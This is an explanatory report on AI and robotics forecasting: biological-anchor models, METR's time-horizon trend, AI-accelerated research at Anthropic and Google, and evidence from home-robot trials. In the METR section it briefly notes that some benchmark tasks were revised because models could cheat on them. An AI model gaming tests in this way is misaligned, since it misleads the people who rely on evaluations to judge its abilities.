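Correcting only the assumption about algorithmic progress removes most of the error. If Cotra had used the image-recognition study's rate without lowering it, the time would still have been about 18 years.

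The first two rows give different figures for what the forecasters expected. Cotra's inputs for the years after 2025 multiply to about 2.4-fold a year, which is closer to Crox's figure. If Crox's figure is right, the forecast was even further off than Alexander says. All the rows are also simpler than her model, which put limits on spending and algorithmic progress.

By the same formula, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by about one year at 10.7-fold annual growth. The medians of the lowest and highest anchors are 13 orders of magnitude apart, so choosing one instead of the other moves the date by more than 12 years even at that speed. But Alexander finds that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the model's results, because the higher and lower anchors roughly cancel out.

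### The threshold nobody has observed

Alexander writes that Crox's corrected version of Davidson's model predicts AGI in 2030, about when many people now expect it, and concludes that the approach was sound apart from one badly estimated input. Crox's own account supports that conclusion less strongly. Using Epoch AI's growth rates moved the date for automating the whole economy from about 2040 to late 2034. To reach about 2030, Crox also had to reduce the computation required from 10^36 effective FLOP to 2 × 10^32.

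Crox based the lower requirement on what AI models could already do, not on biology. He estimated that the best models of 2024 had used about 10^27 effective FLOP and could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. He then used Davidson's estimate of how much more computation it would take to reach 100%. The 2.5% is a guess from a plausible range of 1% to 10%. In Crox's cautious scenario, which starts from 1% and assumes slower progress, full automation doesn't come until around 2035.

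Correct growth rates don't show that the brain was the right basis for estimating how much computation AGI needs. Someone who had picked 3 × 10^34 FLOP at random would have got the same date from the same trends. We can't test the estimate until AGI exists and we can measure how much computation it takes. Agreement with current forecasts is weak evidence for the estimate, especially since many of the forecasters have read Cotra.

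Events since 2020 roughly test the low end of the forecast. Growth of 10.7-fold a year for six years from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP gives the equivalent of about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is above the median of Cotra's lifetime anchor, 10^28, and below her short-horizon anchor, 10^31. The world economy is growing far more slowly than the 30% a year she used to define transformative AI, so the lifetime anchor looks too low, unless a transformative model already exists and the economy hasn't had time to respond.

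Alexander also thinks the short-horizon anchor is ruled out, because AI can already do tasks that take people seconds and is making progress on tasks that take hours. But Cotra's horizon is how long a model waits for feedback during training, not the length of the tasks it can do once trained. A model that learned mostly by predicting the next word can still write a program that would take a person an afternoon.

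Yudkowsky's record is also hard to score. He expected AGI sooner than Cotra did, and forecasts have since moved toward earlier dates. But he gave few numbers apart from a half-serious, even-odds bet on 2030. He also expected developers to find a different route to AGI if the existing one would take until the 2050s. Alexander thinks the existing route produced results sooner instead, with no change drastic enough to count as a new paradigm.

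The best evidence for a new route is the reasoning models that appeared in 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with only about 2.5 times as much computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used roughly 100 times as much as the one before. A forecaster who looked only at training computation would have expected a much smaller improvement. Reasoning models still grew out of the same kind of network, so they are clearer support for Yudkowsky's point that knowledge matters than for his view that biology is irrelevant.

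None of this tests a forecast about household robots. Epoch AI's threefold gain from better algorithms comes from language models, which learn from existing text, and a robot's control system may not improve at the same rate. Davidson's 20% and 100% refer to cognitive tasks. His model later automates physical work too, but it counts an AI as able to do a job if an organization could adapt to it within a year, excluding the time needed to build enough robots.

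## Projecting trends in AI abilities

A forecaster who distrusts biological anchors can instead measure what AI systems do now and extend the trend. This requires a scale that works for models from both 2019 and 2026. Most tests don't work for both, because weak models score near zero and strong ones near 100%.

METR measures AIs by their time horizon, which is the length of the tasks they can complete at a stated success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person takes to do it, not the time the AI takes, since AI agents usually finish several times faster. Cotra's formula used a different horizon, which concerned feedback during training. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

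### From a stopwatch to a doubling time

METR first pays people to do the tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a computer can check the result. emptysqua.re's *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* explains that people earned extra for speed or success, and failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or took more than eight hours. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person one hour and another person four counts as two hours long.

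These people are professionals with about five years' experience on average, but they are new to each project. So a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

METR then gives each model six attempts at every task and fits a curve to the results, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The curve can be written as:

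chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person takes to do the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is four hours and *b* is 1. The model then has a 50% chance of completing a four-hour task, an 80% chance for a one-hour task and a 20% chance for a 16-hour task, so its 80% horizon is one hour. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes the 80% figure as more useful for deciding how much work to hand over without review.

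A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks whose length is close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded in every attempt at about a third, failed in every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The doubling time comes from comparing models released at different dates. GPT-2 had a 50% horizon of two seconds in early 2019, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 50 minutes in early 2025. That 1,500-fold increase is 10.6 doublings in 72 months, or one every 6.8 months. METR used all the leading models from those years and got a doubling time of about seven months.

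### How the trend has changed

METR published that result in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* in March 2025. METR predicted that if the trend continued for another two to four years, AI agents would be able to do a wide range of week-long tasks.

In January 2026 METR revised its set of tasks and re-tested 14 models, as *Time Horizon 1.1* describes. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, mostly because the old versions were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on. The revision made recent progress look faster.

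| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days, using the original results for the oldest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Under the new tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, even though the models had not changed. Because the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the trend line became steeper.

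Growth stayed fast in 2026. In January, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By early March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already felt much too conservative.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November, after adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the best models could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In 2025, METR had predicted this for 2027 at the earliest, so its prediction was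 slightly too cautious for software tasks.

### From a horizon to a date

In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it reported an 80% horizon of three hours and six minutes, or 3.1 hours. To estimate when AI will reach a longer horizon, a forecaster needs only the doubling time:

months = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

| Target at 80% success | Doublings needed | Date at four months each | Date at seven months each |
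|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours, one working day | 1.4 | October 2026 | February 2027 |
| 167 hours, one working month | 5.75 | April 2028 | September 2029 |

The November results allow a rough check of the first row. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week is about 40 hours, presumably at 50% success, so it must be converted to an 80% horizon. METR warned in its May update that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, which suggests that Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, or about five times its 80% horizon. If the same ratio applied to GPT-6 Astra, its 80% horizon was about eight hours when it came out in or shortly before September. That is slightly longer than the four-month projection for that date, while the seven-month projection is less than five hours.

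Starting from Opus 4.6 gives a similar result. Going from 12 hours in February to 40 in September takes 1.7 doublings of about four months each. But METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and if the true figure was at the top of that range, there was no progress by September. It is also too early to check the second row, so the four-month rate has held only over a short period.

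### Weak points in the measurement

The confidence intervals are so wide because METR has few very long tasks. The January set had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. Small choices in the analysis also matter more once a model succeeds at nearly every task. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR reported that fixing one statistical mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had affected earlier models less.

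The estimated doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, treating the times humans take to complete the tasks as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At four months per doubling, an error that large would shift a forecast date by about five months.

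One possible bias would affect the doubling time itself. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks took less time than a typical professional would need. Recent models would then have longer horizons than METR reports, and the true growth would be faster.

The scale may also be uneven. METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI than shorter ones, so raising an AI's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4's time horizon was about 3.5 minutes in 2023, so some of the rapid growth that followed may have come from crossing this easier range, but that can't explain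 the growth from five hours to a week.

### Steady growth or a faster curve

METR compared several curves for models released up to March 2025, and exponential growth fitted much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up toward infinity. Progress has since been faster than that trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields, which suits reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for correct results. Epoch AI warned that progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work.

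If the acceleration came from an increase in reinforcement learning, growth could slow again. A company can increase this training very quickly while it uses a small share of the company's computing power, but once that share is large, the training can grow only as fast as the total computing power.

The *AI 2027* scenario instead assumes that the trend will keep speeding up. One argument is that an AI that can manage a month-long project may need few new skills to manage a year-long one. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, AI would reach the working-month horizon in the table after 18 months instead of 23. After 40 months the formula gives an infinite horizon, so AGI would arrive by then whatever horizon it requires. A few recent points on a graph are not enough evidence for an assumption that affects the forecast this much.

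### What horizon would count as AGI

Nobody has established how long a horizon AGI would need. The table starts from a 50% horizon of 40 hours in September 2026 and shows how much the forecast depends on the horizon chosen.

| Possible threshold | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month, 167 hours | 2.1 | Spring 2027 | Late 2027 |
| One working year, 2,000 hours | 5.6 | Mid-2028 | Early 2030 |
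| A 30-year career, 60,000 hours | 10.6 | Late 2029 | Late 2032 |

None of these thresholds matches the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, which covers every mainly non-physical occupation. A time horizon measured on software tasks can't show whether AI can negotiate or teach well.

Many jobs also contain no long tasks. METR would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because people could divide them up. By that rule, someone who answers twenty-minute support calls for 30 years never does a task longer than twenty minutes. An AI with a short time horizon could be enough for that job if it hardly ever failed. Developing a new product is different, because a bad decision may not cause trouble for months.

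The required success rate matters just as much. An AI that completes 80% of day-long tasks has a 33% chance of completing five in a row, if its failures are independent. With *b* equal to 1, as in the earlier example, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has a 99% horizon of 24 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

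### Screens, roads and physical work

METR applied the method to other fields in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), using existing tests. Many tests of programming and reasoning gave horizons of an hour or more. The horizon for visual computer use (looking at a screen and clicking as a person would) was only about two minutes, though METR thought poor software tools might be part of the reason. This horizon was growing at a similar rate to the others. At four months per doubling, a two-minute horizon would take about 20 months to reach an hour.

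AI improved much more slowly at driving. METR's data on Tesla's driver-assistance software implied a doubling time of well over a year. These results are from 2025, but METR still expects time horizons to differ by several powers of ten across all economically valuable work.

The comparison is a good reason not to apply the software trend to robots. Visual computer use tests whether an AI can find things and act on them, but a badly aimed click rarely breaks anything, and on-screen buttons can't slip out of a robot's grip. Driving happens in the physical world, but a car mainly has to avoid touching things, while a household robot has to handle them all day.

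METR's curve works because software tasks that take people longer are usually harder for AI, but this link is much weaker in physical work. A person can get a key out of a full pocket in three seconds, while most robots would struggle to do it at all. Machines already sweep warehouses, which might take the same person three hours. Keeping house for six months is also not a six-month task, because it consists mostly of short chores. For robots, failure rates in unfamiliar homes are therefore more informative than time horizons.

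### Benchmark scores and office work

Even in an office, most work is less tidy than METR's tasks. METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a computer ran tests on it. A program might pass every test but still be too badly written to use.

The November update therefore included tasks that need judgment. In one, AI models designed new evaluations for METR, whose staff found none useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Both tasks are relevant to forecasts because AI research involves choosing what to test and recognizing good ideas.

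*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's employees do. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, though the two scored almost the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analyzing a data center.

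On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes it harder to fix the other problems by having an AI check its own drafts. Epoch AI is a small research group with high standards, so the results may be less discouraging for routine office work.

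The largest reported gap is in AI companies' data on their own use of AI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's data with an estimate of METR's 80% horizon based on other benchmarks. The estimate for the best models on September 1 was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. This implies internal horizons of about 12 and nine minutes.

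The 26.7-hour figure is probably too high, because the horizon would have had to double about every five weeks from METR's 3.1 hours in May to reach it. If we use the rough figure of eight hours, the gap shrinks to about 40-fold for OpenAI and 50-fold for Google, which is still very large.

Some of this gap may come from the tasks that employees choose. If more than a fifth of their requests are impossible or too vague, no AI can succeed 80% of the time. METR removes such tasks from its tests, but they are still part of office work. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend. If that continues, a forecast based on METR's trend will be too early for ordinary work, even if it is right about well-specified software tasks.

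### AI's effect on AI research

Davidson's model depended on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. METR looked for this effect at Anthropic from August to October 2026. Its staff spent eleven weeks there, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

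METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't be surprising. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval from METR of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate was 1.4 times. The estimates may differ because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less finely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

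METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. On the simplest reading, without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. Outsiders can't check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

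In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) gives two of the reasons: the company's internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google credited the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment. But in an interview published by The News International in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

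Both of Google's statements could be true. If each new improvement takes more effort than the last, AI's help might be just enough to keep progress steady. The two companies also used different indexes, so their results aren't directly comparable.

If AI doubled the pace of progress everywhere, a four-month doubling time would fall to two months, and the 80% horizon would reach a working month in about April 2027 instead of April 2028. METR's time horizons for public models don't show such a speedup so far. The November doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is longer than the 89 days METR calculated in January for models released since 2024, though the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

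## Judging progress towards robots that can handle unfamiliar tasks

METR gets its trend line by giving the same set of tasks to old and new AI models. Robots have no such record, so forecasters rely mostly on demonstrations by the companies that build them. Each company chooses its own robot, room and objects, and often chooses which attempts to show.

### What to look for in a demonstration

In October 2026 the Chinese company Unitree released a video of its H2-X humanoid lifting a car off a trapped person and pulling a pedestrian out of traffic. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), the video never shows whether an operator was controlling the robot. A demonstration by remote control, or teleoperation, can show that a robot's body is strong and quick enough for a job, but not whether software could do the job alone.

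People can also help the robot when they set up the scene again between attempts, which roboticists call a reset. If an engineer smooths out each shirt before the robot folds it, the robot skips much of the hard part. A good test changes how the objects lie each time. Speed is easy to check unless the company has sped up the video. Epoch AI found footage of robots tidying bedrooms that ran at up to ten times real speed.

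A success rate means little unless we know what counts as one attempt. Two companies, Figure and Sunday, tested robots in unfamiliar homes in 2026. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's humanoid succeeded in 56% of its trials. Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) reports a 99.1% success rate for folding laundry.

Figure and Sunday scored their robots differently. To pass Figure's living-room test, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, and any safety intervention by a person counted as a failure, according to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* from the Chinese news service 腾讯科技. Sunday scored each garment separately. If failures are independent, a robot that puts away each toy with 96% reliability will clear a room of 14 toys only 56% of the time, while a robot that folds each garment with 99.1% reliability will finish a load of 15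 without a failure 87% of the time. This calculation is only an illustration, because Figure's reported 56% success rate also covers making beds and folding towels, but the difference in scoring probably explains a good part of the gap between the companies' results.

Transfer is harder to judge because a robot can have it in some respects but not others. A robot that folds a new shirt in a new bedroom has handled an unfamiliar object and an unfamiliar place, but it may be unable to make the bed. Figure described its test as "zero-shot", meaning that the robot had not trained in those homes or with those objects, but it had already trained on all three chores elsewhere.

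### Where robots stood in February 2026

Epoch AI assessed robots on 14 tasks in February 2026, using the best robot for each one regardless of its shape. It left out robots that follow a script or depend on an operator, which excludes most industrial robots. It sorted the tasks into five levels of readiness:

- Early research stage: robots have shown only fragments of the task.
- Significant limits in lab: robots have shown individual skills, with severe restrictions.
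- Validated in lab: robots can do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled conditions.
- Pilot deployment: robots do the task in the real world, but in few places or with a narrow scope.
- Production deployment: robots do the task commercially, safely and well enough to be worth the money.

| Task | Level | Success rate | Speed | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Production deployment | Over 99%, possibly 99.9% | Close to a person's | Many kinds of item, in a building arranged for the robot |
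| Delivering food | Pilot deployment | No figure; wheeled robots occasionally get stuck | About 7 km/h on wheels | Small zones in a handful of cities |
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% for T-shirts and shorts, 75% for harder items such as jeans | About five times slower for towels, at least ten for jeans | 50 new items in a new home |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | Validated in lab | 95% | About four times slower | None shown |
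| Inserting small objects, such as keys | Significant limits in lab | About 52% across one company's set of hard tasks | Three to five times slower | None shown |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research stage | No robot has tried the whole task | Unknown | None shown |

The warehouse figure comes from interviews with roboticists, not from a published test. Vulcan, a fixed arm that Amazon uses for this work, can handle a book or a bag of Skittles. When it can't manage an item, it calls for a person, which is practical because the warehouse is staffed. Robots that only have to move around are more advanced than robots that handle objects, because being 10 centimeters off does no harm when crossing a room but does when reaching for a glass.

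The evidence for package sorting was an hour of uncut video from Figure, which is much better than a short edited clip. For furniture assembly, the closest example was a robot in Berkeley that positioned one type of plank while a person drove all the screws. The last plank had special handles for the robot to grip.

Robots didn't earn a high level for doing a narrow version of a task reliably. One system plugged in four types of rigid connector with 100% success, taking 27 seconds for each, but no robot had tried to connect the cables inside a cramped computer case. In laundry, robots from the company DYNA folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check, but a family's laundry is much more varied than identical towels.

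### What changed by December

Robots improved the most at home laundry. Sunday tested its wheeled robot, Memo, in July on nine types of garment in homes it had never seen, with no extra training for any of them. Memo folded 778 garments in 785 attempts, taking a median of two minutes and 13 seconds per garment. Sunday fixed the scoring rules in advance, but it ran and graded the test itself. It left out socks, underwear and bras because people usually pair or sort those instead of folding them.

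In the autumn, Sunday put its Memo robot in 20 homes picked from a waiting list. Over several weeks, Memo did 121 folding jobs and handled 1,860 garments with no hardware failures, according to 周 (2026), in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*. It worked without teleoperation 99.8% of the time, and human takeovers lasted less than three minutes on average. By Epoch AI's definitions, this moves home laundry up a level, to pilot deployment.

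The 99.8% is the share of time Memo worked without help, so it doesn't show how often people stepped in. At the average speed Memo reached in July, 1,860 garments would take about 72 hours, and 0.2% of that is roughly nine minutes. That could be about three interventions of almost three minutes each, or about 17 of 30 seconds each, which is one for every seven loads of laundry. The number of interventions matters more than their total length to an owner who wants to go out while the robot works. The 99.8% also doesn't measure how well the robot folds.

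In September, Figure tested its new model, Helix 2.5, in 30 homes. *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, reports that it succeeded in 237 of 420 trials. Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, posted four hours of video from the homes, in which failures are harder to hide than in a highlight reel. But a robot that fails to finish 44% of jobs without help isn't yet much use to a family.

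There is less evidence of transfer to new tasks. In April, Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) described the "first signs" of a model combining skills it had learned separately, for example to use a kitchen appliance that was new to it. In August, the American company Generalist released GEN-1.5, which can attempt a task after watching a person do it for three to 12 seconds, with the objects in new positions. After it had learned to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, researchers replaced the brush with a banana, and the model used that to sweep instead.

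极客公园's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*, a Chinese report on the release, points out that such a short demonstration can't teach a robot how to grasp or control an object. It only indicates which of its existing abilities the model should use. The way companies sell these models also suggests that transfer to new tasks is limited. Physical Intelligence began offering its models to other robot companies in October. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a standard procedure in which customers upload data from their own task and train the model further on it. Most customers could skip this training if the models could already handle new tasks reliably.

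### How robot foundation models learn

Most of these robots run on a robot foundation model, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, which can answer questions about a picture. Levine told Patel that Physical Intelligence adapts such a model by adding an action expert, a component that turns the model's output into continuous movements. If asked to clean a kitchen, the model may first generate a written step, such as picking up a dish, and the action expert then computes how to move the arm.

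The model gets its knowledge of objects from pictures and text, but it has to learn movement from somewhere else. Each source has a drawback:

- Demonstrations are the most direct. A person steers the robot through a task, often hundreds of times, while it records its cameras and joints. This is slow, so some companies record people instead. Sunday's volunteers do housework in a sensor glove that costs about $200 to make and closely matches Memo's hand, according to IT之家's *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (2026).
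- Simulation is cheap and works well for walking and flying. It is unreliable for handling objects, because friction and tiny changes of shape are hard to model. An error of less than a millimeter can decide whether a robot carries a glass or drops it.
- Online video shows people doing almost every chore, but software can't yet recover the exact movements of their fingers in three dimensions.
- Practice lets a robot learn from its own successes and failures. Levine says this takes far too long unless the robot already knows roughly what to do, so developers usually leave it until last.

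Training a robot model on broad data before adapting it to a particular task seems worth the effort. Epoch AI cites a comparison by the Toyota Research Institute, which ran 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. A foundation model adapted to each task matched or beat models trained for that task alone in nearly every case.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Language models learned from the internet, but robots have no comparable source of training data. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley who co-founded the package-sorting company Ambi Robotics, wrote in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data behind a large vision-language model. Robots need video paired with the motor commands that produced each movement, and the largest such collection he knew of held about one year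 of data. Companies had gathered it in under a year, but at about that pace they would need 100,000 years to match the vision-language data.

By April 2026, Generalist had more than 500,000 hours of real-world data, or about 57 years, which cuts the gap from 100,000-fold to about 1,750-fold. Figure says that Index, its collection of recordings of people, grows by about 35 minutes every second, or 2,100 years of data per year. Figure would need 48 years to collect 100,000 years' worth at a constant rate, but less than six if the rate doubled every year. But recordings of people contain no motor commands for a robot, so an hour of them may be less useful for training robots than an hour of the data Goldberg describes.

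Nobody knows whether a robot needs 100,000 years of data. Levine compared his company's data with the datasets used to train models on both images and text, and estimated a gap of only 10- to 100-fold. He also noted that each moment of a robot's experience looks much like the one before, which makes years a crude measure of data.

Sunday has evidence that the choice of data matters at least as much as the amount. A model it trained on an eighth of its data, selected for quality, folded laundry successfully 76% of the time, compared with 64% for a model trained on half the data without that selection.

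### Does more data reliably produce better robots?

Language models improve predictably as developers add data and computing power, so forecasters can extrapolate their progress. Several companies now report the same pattern for robots. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* presented this pattern as what robotics had been missing. The company's next model, GEN-1, raised average success on a set of simple tasks from 64% to 99%. But The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026) notes that GEN-1 also used better algorithms, so the gain can't be attributed to more data alone. Generalist itself said that GEN-1 can't do every task and that some tasks need more than 99% reliability to be useful.

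Figure ran a cleaner experiment, comparing two models with the same design and the same training on the three chores. Only one had first been trained on the Index recordings. That model succeeded in 56% of trials and the other in 9%. Sunday varied the amount of early training and tested each model 50 times in familiar settings and 50 times in unfamiliar ones.

| Share of Sunday's broad training data | Success in familiar settings | Success in unfamiliar settings |
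|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 14% |
| 12% | 100% | 90% |
| 25% | 100% | 92% |
| 50% | 100% | 96% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

The model in the top row performed almost perfectly in its company's own laboratory but failed six times out of seven elsewhere, which shows why such in-house demonstrations are poor evidence. The result in the bottom row is less certain than it looks, because a robot that fails 6% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 50 trials without a failure.

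These results are strong evidence that broad data helps robots cope with new places. The Chinese company Xiaomi found the same pattern in real environments its robots hadn't seen, and reported in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* that larger models helped too. But Sunday's four models with broad training cover only an eightfold range of data and a single chore, so a forecaster can't use them to estimate how much data cooking will take. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that others in the industry say Figure's model can't generalize at all. That claim is too strong for new homes and new towels, but Figure's experiment provides no evidence about whether the model can generalize to new chores.

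### Levine's case for about 2030

Levine thinks robots will collect this data themselves once they are useful enough to deploy. He calls this a flywheel. A robot that does one job tolerably well is put to work, its experience improves the model, and the better model can do more jobs. So he cares more about how much data is needed to start this process than about how much a finished robot needs.

His five-year median for a robot that runs a household dates from 2025, so it points to about 2030. It was an informal answer. He first said "single-digit" years, and settled on five when Patel pressed him for a number. He gave several reasons for expecting fast progress:

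- Computer vision is far better than it was in 2009, when Google began working on self-driving cars, so robots start from a stronger position.
- A robot can recover from many household mistakes. Parents let a child wash dishes unsupervised but not drive a car, and a robot that drops a sock can pick it up and learn from the error.
- Language models supply common sense. A robot can work out what a sign about a slippery floor means without falling over first.
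- People working beside a robot can teach it by talking. Physical Intelligence found that once a model was fairly competent, spoken instructions such as "pick up the cup" were useful training data.
- Models combine what they know in ways nobody planned. One of the company's robots accidentally picked up two T-shirts, found that the second was in the way, and put it back in the bin.

Goldberg agrees about the flywheel, and Ambi's machines are an example. In four years, they collected 22 years of data while sorting more than 100 million packages. They still drop a package a few times an hour, and a person helps. But Goldberg doubts that learning alone will make robots good enough to start work. He recommends combining it with conventional engineering, in which people program parts of the system using geometry and physics.

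The flywheel also needs a large fleet. If 20 home robots each work for an hour a day, they will take 68 years to match Generalist's 500,000 hours. 10,000 robots would take 50 days, but that requires 10,000 families who want one. A robot that only folds laundry also collects data mostly about laundry. Goldberg makes a similar point about factories, where thousands of welding arms work around the clock but produce almost no data worth learning from, because they repeat the same movements.

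Levine has a financial reason to be optimistic, because he co-founded a company whose value depends on general-purpose robots working, but he also sees results before outsiders do. His hope for a robot that does one useful job within a year or two can already be partly tested. Sunday, a different company, began a trial of its robot Memo about a year later. That roughly fits his timeline, though the families in the trial were volunteers testing an early version.

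### Brooks and the sense of touch

Brooks published almost the opposite view in September 2025, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Figure and Tesla had both announced that they would train humanoids on video of people using their hands. Brooks called it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect such robots to replace manual workers within decades. He predicted that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away. Brooks has a commercial interest too, since his company builds wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment.

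His argument starts with the hand. Its hairless skin contains about 17,000 touch receptors, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip. Some respond to steady pressure and others to the faint vibration of an object starting to slip. In a video from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, a Swedish neuroscientist, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbles, drops matches and takes four times as long, even though she can still see and feel the rest of her hand.

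Brooks then argues that learning from huge amounts of data worked for speech, images and text because engineers had already spent decades learning how to record and transmit these signals in a form that kept what people need. Telephone engineers, for instance, had worked out which parts of a voice a listener must hear. But we have no standard way to record, store and play back what a hand feels, so a model trained on video lacks the information that Brooks thinks matters most.

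### Could other sensors do the job?

The part of this argument that draws on biology is weak. The woman with numb fingers had spent her life learning to use touch and then suddenly lost it. A machine that never had touch might learn to do the same job another way, just as aircraft fly without flapping their wings. One of Brooks's readers made this objection and suggested infrared, ultrasound and several other kinds of sensor. Brooks replied that he was arguing only against relying on ordinary cameras.

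Another reader mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from other people's and that she couldn't do many factory jobs.

The stronger part of his argument, that cameras miss some information about contact, doesn't depend on how human hands work. When someone reaches into a bag and finds their keys, no camera outside the bag can see what their fingers are touching. A camera also can't directly see how hard a gripper is squeezing a glass. Any robot that does these tasks needs some source of information about contact, though it could be much simpler than the human hand's 17,000 receptors.

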